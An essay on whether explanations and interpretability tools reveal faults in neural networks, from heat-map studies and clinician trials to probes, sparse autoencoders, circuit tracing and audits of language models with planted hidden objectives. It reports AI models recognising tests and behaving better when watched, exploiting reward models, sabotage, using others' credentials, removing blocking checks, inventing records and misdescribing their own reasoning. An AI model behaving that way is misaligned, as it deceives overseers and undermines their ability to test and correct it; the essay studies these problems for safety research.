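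The tests covered four attribution methods, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation. They also covered two other kinds of explanation: TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty networks' attribution maps averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 in similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. Normal networks ignored the tag, but their maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily suspect a sound network. When the images contained no tag, the maps gave no clear sign of a fault. The attribution methods struggled to detect the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for. TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the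 tag and the stripes, but only when someone had defined them as concepts.

These similarity scores use SSIM, the measure that Binder and colleagues criticised, so the exact figures may not mean much. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and only some were warned about possible shortcuts. Those who weren't warned gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of the explanations. Among those who were warned, the median was 2 with TCAV, 3 with the other explanations and 4 with no explanation.

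Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. This seems slightly harsh, since two of the explanations lowered the median rating for the faulty network by a point without lowering it for the normal one. Still, a developer who is merely unsure about a network has not found its shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different scoring method and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. However, a good score would only show that an explanation contains a clue, which a person could still miss.

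One likely reason Lapuschkin and colleagues found a tag that nobody had told them about is that they examined heat maps of the pictures that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues' measure for unknown shortcuts, by contrast, assumes that the developer sees only images without the shortcut. Surveying a whole training set, as SpRAy does, should therefore work better than inspecting a few convenient examples. The tag was also easier to find because it was a distinct object in one place, unlike a blurred background.

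Shortcuts are easier to recognise when the input features have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many hospital records. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Anyone can see that the model could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed.

### What happens when users see explanations

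Experiments on users mostly examine how people decide whether to accept a particular prediction, which is a different task from finding a network's faults. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI was more accurate than the people using it. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would therefore have raised their score, and letting the AI decide alone would have raised it further.

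Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone in the comparison saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words or sentences in the reviews, and for the logic questions it gave a short, human-written argument for the answer.

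Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI explained its preferred answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled. On book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious enough for people to learn to be wary.

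Poor explanations may not fully account for these results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem with a model that needed no separate explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw the exact weights it used, which cannot misrepresent the model because they are the model.

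People who saw a simple two-feature version of the model were better at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, though doing so would have made them more accurate. For the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this in the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

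The likely cause was information overload. In the final experiment, the researchers showed some participants a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the model better in an earlier experiment, where everyone made their own estimates first. So people can understand a model's rule without noticing when it doesn't fit. This is a problem for interpretable models as well as for post-hoc explanations, although these participants were not property experts.

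The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. They then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the images.

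Without AI, the clinicians were accurate 73.0% of the time. The AI changed this as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, prediction and explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, but this did not protect clinicians from the models' errors.

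### Where the experiments stood in 2026

Reviews of this research often reach different conclusions because they make different comparisons. Haag (2026) combined experiments with 4,589 participants, comparing decisions made with explained AI to decisions made without AI. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), found that explained AI improved performance but that the explanations were not the decisive cause. Measuring what an explanation adds requires comparing decisions made with it to decisions made with the same prediction alone.

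The most encouraging count comes from a 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* It found 34 studies that measured the effect on clinical decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnosis and four reported no significant change. Here too, the improvements may come partly from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In one of the 23, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heat maps, but the predictions may account for much of that gain.

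*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), by Senoner and colleagues, is more convincing because it compared experts who saw an AI's predictions with heat maps to experts who saw only the predictions. In two preregistered experiments, the experts inspected factory products or chest X-rays. Radiologists with heat maps identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than those without. Experts with heat maps were more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues had not found.

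Expertise may explain part of the difference, since a radiologist can recognise when a highlighted patch of lung looks healthy, although Jabbour and colleagues' participants were also clinicians. They used systematically biased models and had to choose between several possible causes of respiratory failure rather than locate a lesion. A heat map may help most when the task is to locate something, because the user can look at the highlighted area. That would fit both results, though neither experiment tested it.

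Explanations can also help people decide which cases to hand over to an AI. In two experiments, *Knowing (Not) to Know* gave some domain experts an explanation of an AI's overall logic before a series of prediction tasks. It found that they judged their own ability more accurately, which led them to delegate to the AI more often and more effectively. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that explanations could teach people which features matter and when to rely on the AI. Such learning is not guaranteed, however. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, and explanations still did not raise overall accuracy.

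In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), fluent explanations from language models made people rely more on AI predictions, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and persuasive explanations slowed decisions. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led them to accept more incorrect advice. Individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

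### The "false hope" argument in medicine

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanation methods were unlikely to help clinicians make decisions about individual patients. They accepted that explanations can be useful for examining a model's general behaviour, but thought that a clinician looking at one patient often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense and must fall back on intuition. They recommended rigorous validation instead, on data from both the developers' own source and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

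Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the clinician does not know whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. But if an explanation singles out a patient's weight and blood glucose, the clinician knows what those are and can consider whether they should matter. The distinction is fair, and the priest's visits illustrate it. Still, the role of a clearly named feature may be hard to understand, as the apartment experiments showed with bathrooms. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several doctors thought the features in the explanations were physiologically implausible. Such features could be a sign of a bad model or of a pattern the doctors didn't know about.

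Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between explanation and validation. They think every medical AI system needs thorough evaluation, but point out that clinical trials are slow and expensive and sometimes recruit unrepresentative patients. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept this without changing their advice about bedside decisions.

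Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, also defend the use of explanations in clinical care. They cite Senoner and colleagues' findings on radiologists, and note that doctors rely on human experts whose explanations are also biased and don't reproduce the reasoning that led to their judgements. The comparison shows that an imperfect explanation can be worth having, but only experiments can establish whether heat maps improve decisions. To reduce over-reliance, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians wait, or commit to their own judgement, before they see the AI's advice. The apartment experiments give some support to asking for a judgement first, which a hospital could do without showing any explanation.

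Validation could also miss faults, since DeGrave and colleagues found a shortcut that could survive an outside test. A hospital could therefore require developers to search for shortcuts with saliency maps and confirm them by editing images, without showing the maps to clinicians. The trials of clinicians have little bearing on that use, because a developer can examine thousands of cases and run follow-up experiments. But the evidence for it is largely published successes, so it is unclear how often developers studied the maps and missed a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, missed the blue padding when they inspected the maps by hand.

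## Can looking inside language models find faults that tests miss?

A developer who suspects that an image classifier relies on a shortcut can edit the images and run it again. Language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, are harder to check this way because they accept almost any text and can reply with pages of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives two reasons why tests can miss faults. Some serious failures may be too rare to turn up in routine use, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Mechanistic interpretability might help with both problems because anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes while producing an answer, although it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

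### Probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called an activation vector. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector, x, and computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, b is a bias, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher runs the model on requests that people have labelled, records the activation vectors, and fits w and b so that p is high for the harmful requests, without changing the model.

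Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. If their activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on texts about cats, that vector can serve as w, the "cat" direction. A new text with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) has a dot product with w of 0.665, and one with (0, 0.9, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.035, so the first text is more likely to be about cats.

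Probes take little enough compute to run constantly, but like any classifier, they can learn shortcuts. If most of the harmful training examples mention weapons, a probe may detect weapons and miss a request for help with fraud. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations controls its behavior by steering: they add or subtract the direction while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives the example of refusals. If a single direction controls whether a chatbot refuses a request, then removing that direction should make the chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. An experiment can refute this claim about the inside of the network, unlike the explanations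 that most heat maps offer.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require a researcher who already knows what to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody has named in advance. Reading neurons one at a time can miss such concepts, because a network can also represent a concept by a combination of neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With thousands of neurons, such combinations could represent far more concepts than there are neurons, an arrangement that researchers call superposition.

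A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a mixture of a few items from a very long list. The items are called features, and there may be millions of them. The autoencoder first computes a strength for each feature and then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

f = ReLU(We x + be)

x̂ = Wd f + bd

Training adjusts the constants in We, be, Wd and bd to minimise

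loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fi

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, so that a person only has to consider a few features at a time. The constant λ sets how strongly this term penalizes the use of features. Training also fixes the length of each feature's direction in Wd at 1, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

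Reducing one term can increase the other. Suppose a vector consists of one feature at strength 3, and λ is 1. The loss is then (3 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 2.5 rather than 3. A feature whose true strength is below 0.5 gets a strength of zero, so the description omits it. Later designs reduce this bias, but a short description of a complicated vector still leaves something out.

The information a sparse autoencoder leaves out can matter a good deal. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Google DeepMind considers this kind of error significant and sees no sign that it will disappear.

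Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but these names have often been too narrow. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

Two experiments from 2025 raise a more basic doubt about the features that sparse autoencoders find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, the runs shared just 30% of their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of models with random weights. The resulting features scored similarly to those from trained models on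 a standard automatic measure of how well a short description fits a feature.

The first result means that an autoencoder's list of a model's concepts is not the only possible one, though two different lists could each be accurate but incomplete. The second resembles Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test for heat maps. Text has a lot of structure before a network processes it, and a random network preserves some of that structure, much as some heat maps of random networks still show the outline of a bird. A feature that is easy to name is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the concept. Whether the feature is useful has to be tested separately, on a task.

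In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Classifiers that could use only a small number of autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. The team had predicted that a classifier people could interpret would also be more robust, and this turned out to be largely false. The result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that interpretability will also bring reliability, although it concerns only one family of methods.

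In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, the team's leader, says autoencoders are still useful for suggesting ideas when researchers don't know what is happening in a model. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, Nanda says, probes and steering vectors work better. Autoencoders may therefore be most useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for, though success is also hardest to measure on those faults.

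### Tracing a computation

Circuit tracing tries to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, one prompt at a time, which even a perfect list of features would not do. Researchers train a readable substitute for part of each layer. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the layer's output instead of copying its input. They then run the substitute on the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the final answer. They keep only the largest contributions to make a diagram of the computation, and check the diagram by changing features in the original model.

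In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A diagram of the model's computation showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model had worked out the state on the way to its answer, and had not just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

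In another example, the same model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. Its answer was correct, so a test of arithmetic would not have revealed that this plausible explanation was false.

In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, another Anthropic researcher, compares this kind of work to biology. Researchers find a part that seems responsible for a behaviour, turn it off, and see whether the behaviour stops. Other parts of the network may compensate, which Google DeepMind calls self-repair, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the part played no role. Anthropic's team also obtained satisfying diagrams for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and these were mostly short.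 But the faults that worry developers most tend to appear when a model works as an agent, which may involve producing thousands of tokens, using software tools and responding to the results.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability pursues the wrong goal. A large model may occupy terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its workings into an explanation a person can grasp, any more than one could for a brain or the weather. They also cite the field's past results, including a study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on how a model with 70 billion parameters picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The resulting explanation held up only partly when the task changed slightly. They would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activations than individual neurons and circuits.

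Their argument is strong against the possibility of a complete account, for much the same reason that Søgaard's tree with a million conditions is opaque. It is much weaker against narrower findings. Researchers can establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its own arithmetic without understanding the whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice is also itself a way of looking inside, since probes and steering vectors also work on large-scale patterns of activation.

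### Turning activations into text

A newer method asks a language model to describe the activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser V, turns an activation vector h into a passage of text, and the second, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training makes this distance as small as possible:

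‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The method is structured like a sparse autoencoder, but with a passage of English in place of the short list of features. Because words are discrete, training cannot simply follow derivatives through the text. It instead uses reinforcement learning, which makes the verbaliser more likely to produce the kinds of descriptions that led to good reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this procedure directly rewards a description for being true, but they found that descriptions grew more informative during training on all three models they examined. For example, the descriptions could reveal what a model had inferred about a user's gender or occupation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it had inferred it was being tested, although nothing in its output would have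 shown this to a reader.

Such a description can be wrong in at least two ways. A false detail doesn't affect the reconstruction if the reconstructor ignores it, and the two copies might come to use a phrase to mean something other than its ordinary meaning. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh warns that the verbaliser can hallucinate the thoughts that people want to monitor. This is an old worry about post-hoc explanations, and fluent English probably makes it worse because a paragraph is more persuasive than a heat map. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with it by confirming their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt. Used this way, the descriptions suggest experiments, as saliency maps did for the COVID-19 classifiers.

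Some of a model's processing may also be easier to describe in words than the rest. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier* describes another Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, which revealed a small "workspace" of concepts that a model can put into words and uses for multi-step reasoning. A monitor that reads only this workspace could miss a fault in the model's more automatic processing.

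### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test all these tools by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it, as Marks and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that scores replies. The researchers taught a language model about supposed errors in this scoring, for instance that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. In effect, its planted objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

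Four teams who knew nothing of this investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and they worked out the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and cleverly chosen prompts. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not work out the objective.

This is good evidence that outside testing can miss a fault that better access reveals, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the errors. Someone who finds those documents can guess a lot without examining any activations. With only one team in the other group, skill or luck might also explain part of the difference.

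Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to separating the two kinds of access. They had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with the comparison tools, and could succeed without the training data. This matters to a company auditing someone else's model, because developers sometimes publish a model's weights but rarely all of its training data.

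*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, which direct questioning does not reveal. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examined activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed no access to a model's internals, especially those that used other language models to write many varied prompts. Some tools that performed well on their own failed to help once the agent had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

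The two findings are compatible, since the tools and target models differed and natural language autoencoders came later. But AuditBench covers a broader selection of faults, and its result gives reason to doubt that more access always makes audits better. We can learn little from either experiment about faults that arise by accident, because researchers who plant a fault have to choose one they can describe. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model trained to do so covertly would presumably be harder to catch.

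### A model that recognised its tests

The best-known example of learning something about a real model by looking inside it involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Before the release, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action.

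A team led by Jack Lindsey then used steering. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt that implied a test and on one that implied a real user, and took the difference as a steering vector. Nanda stresses that this method was crude, since the vector that worked best came from a single pair of prompts. When the team subtracted that vector from the model's activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

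This case comes close to showing that looking inside a model can find faults that tests miss, because tests alone had given the wrong impression. But a behavioural test still found the misbehaviour, once steering had made the test informative again. Nobody had to identify the fault from the activations or understand how the model recognised tests. The success therefore came more from having access to the model's internals than from explaining them.

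The 8% comes from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and the steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the figure doesn't measure how often users would meet it. Subtracting a vector could also disturb something else in the model and cause misbehaviour that would not otherwise occur. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work.

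Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, either. OpenAI studied models that often engaged in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will judge their behaviour. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One possible explanation is that a model guesses what the test measures. If it guesses persistence, for example, ignoring a warning could look like the right answer. A probe that detects only whether the model has recognised a test would therefore give a developer reason to doubt the score, but would not show whether it is too high or too low. A method that could reliably reveal what the model thought the test measured would be more useful.

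Meanwhile, testing has improved without access to models' internals. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour and lets them change the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A fair test of interpretability would compare it with searches like these, since comparing it with a short, fixed list of test questions would make it look too good. AuditBench's result makes the fair comparison look less favourable to interpretability.

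### Giving up on a complete account

The Sonnet 4.5 case and the disappointing autoencoder results both contributed to a change of strategy at Google DeepMind. Its interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks more or less completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks. These resemble the eventual goal but can be checked today, such as finding a planted objective or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user.

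The team thinks it fooled itself for part of 2024, when it kept improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features without knowing how useful an autoencoder with a given error would be. It now recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and inventing something more complicated only when those fail. It regards complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and thinks it should be judged on the same tasks. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports the bleaker view that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

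Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers, as the team admits. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching a model that writes "I should lie now", and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. yogesh objects more generally that researchers should either commit to understanding the machine or admit that they are improving a metric. But the autoencoder work shows that research without proxy tasks also had a metric, which was less informative. A team can at least check a proxy task against new models and replace it when it stops measuring progress toward the real goal.

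This change has brought interpretability closer to testing. The team now judges a claim about a model's internals by whether they can use it to predict or change the model's behaviour, which is roughly what critics of feature attributions had asked for.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenged the pessimism about complete accounts. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons in large language models have one main job, and that researchers had misread the evidence as showing a tangle. He had helped produce that evidence at OpenAI.

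The standard example of a tangled neuron is one in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related concepts, whereas superposition would pack unrelated ones together.

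His preliminary figures are for Qwen3-32B, a model with published weights. A neuron can have different effects when its value is positive and when it is negative, so he treats each direction as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, points out that the 90% is not comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. The earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when Cammarata returned to that model with modern AI tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A sample of that size puts the true share within about four points of 70%, if one accepts his standard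 for "one meaning".

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda is interested in the result but thinks it changes little about the field's overall prospects and that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. "Do it yourself" does not contain "iy", and whether the two belong to one job is a matter of judgement. An ingenious reader can find a common theme in almost any collection of texts.

A better test is whether the theme predicts something surprising. Cammarata has at least one good example, a neuron in a leading language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

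*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises more systematic evidence that Goodfire has since published. Automatically written descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons would be active. In models that use only some of their parts for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised average prediction error by just 2.9%. But average error is the wrong measure for reliability, because a failure that occurs once in a million conversations adds almost nothing to it. The activations behind such a failure could therefore be among those removed.

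testingthewaters objects that much depends on which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying gibberish, newly invented patterns and prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The suggested standard is a sensible one: a description of a model's neurons should predict its behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. On ordinary text, the prompt already tells one most of what the model will do.

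A model can remain hard to understand even when its individual neurons are readable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes a neuron's having several meanings from a network's representing more concepts than it has dimensions. Solving the first problem does not solve the second, because a concept may still depend on a combination of neurons that each have a clear job. In Nanda's deliberately silly example in the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might, when active together, form part of a plan to take over the world. Cammarata would answer that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain, so the combinations should become clearer as more neurons are explained. He says the idea that this could be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative. If it is right, it would revive the search for a complete account,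 but no one has yet used the neurons to find a dangerous fault that other methods had missed.

### Less written reasoning, more need to look inside

Anthropic's team had by then moved in much the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts, but over the previous year had shifted towards work that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

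One reason to look inside language models is that Claude and other AI systems have now attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and its output may not reveal this. Here interpretability is used to explain a fault that is already known, which is the investigator's job in Huang and colleagues' formula.

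The other main reason concerns faults that nobody has found yet. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor them by reading it. Lindsey expects this to work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had listed reading a model's reasoning among the simple methods to try first. If that method is becoming less useful, looking inside models will compare better with outside methods even if tools for reading activations do not improve.

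Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their errors are also hard to count. If a monitor misses a bad intention that the model wrote down, a person can find it later, but an intention that never appeared in the text may leave no trace except the harm. Developers therefore have to estimate how often monitors miss unwritten intentions by testing them on models in which they planted the fault themselves.

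## Can testing establish reliability without explanation or proof?

Researchers judge audits and monitors by testing them on models with planted faults, so even the search for explanations depends on tests. Some philosophers think developers could often skip the explanations, because people can justifiably rely on a network that has performed well for long enough under the right conditions, even if nobody knows how it works. The dispute is over how long the network must perform well and under which conditions, and arithmetic can settle part of it.

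### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on testing without explanation in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Their justification was that patients got better. Treatments based on plausible explanations, by contrast, have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. It took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. London concludes that where people know little about causes, as in much of medicine, careful testing matters more than explanation.

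In London's alternative reading, the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, which is not the same as predicting who needs that care. London therefore wants hospitals to use a network only for the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This is a good rule, but somebody has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in this case people noticed by examining what a model had learned.

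Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that a drug differs from the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say why they prescribed it, for instance because it helped patients with similar symptoms, and colleagues can assess that reason. A diagnostic network takes the place of the doctor rather than the drug. The distinction is sound, but it may not strengthen the objection much. If past success with similar patients is a good reason to prescribe a drug, past accuracy on similar scans seems an equally good reason to rely on a network.

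Ratti and Zuchowski draw a more modest conclusion from the comparison with drugs in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* Drug research and machine learning both rely on associations, with little theory and poorly understood mechanisms. Trials work for drugs despite these features, so the similarity makes trials promising for networks but doesn't guarantee that they will work.

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) looks for other ways to achieve the purposes that explanations are supposed to serve. For example, developers can check a network's decisions and training data for discrimination. When a network and a doctor disagree, it may be enough to know which features each relies on, and tests can reveal that. For justification, Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it.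 *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that people who use machine learning generally reason this way already, without saying so.

Buijsman replies that a network can be reliable on average and still do badly on unusual cases. Software can warn a doctor that an X-ray is unusual, but the warning doesn't show whether the network handled that X-ray sensibly. An explanation might show this, although the experiments with clinicians gave mixed results on whether people can use explanations this way.

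### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of the argument began with computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose that evidence from outside a computation can justify belief in its results, a view they call computational reliabilism. They reason that no person could check every step of a large simulation, so nobody could justifiably believe the results if justification required such a check.

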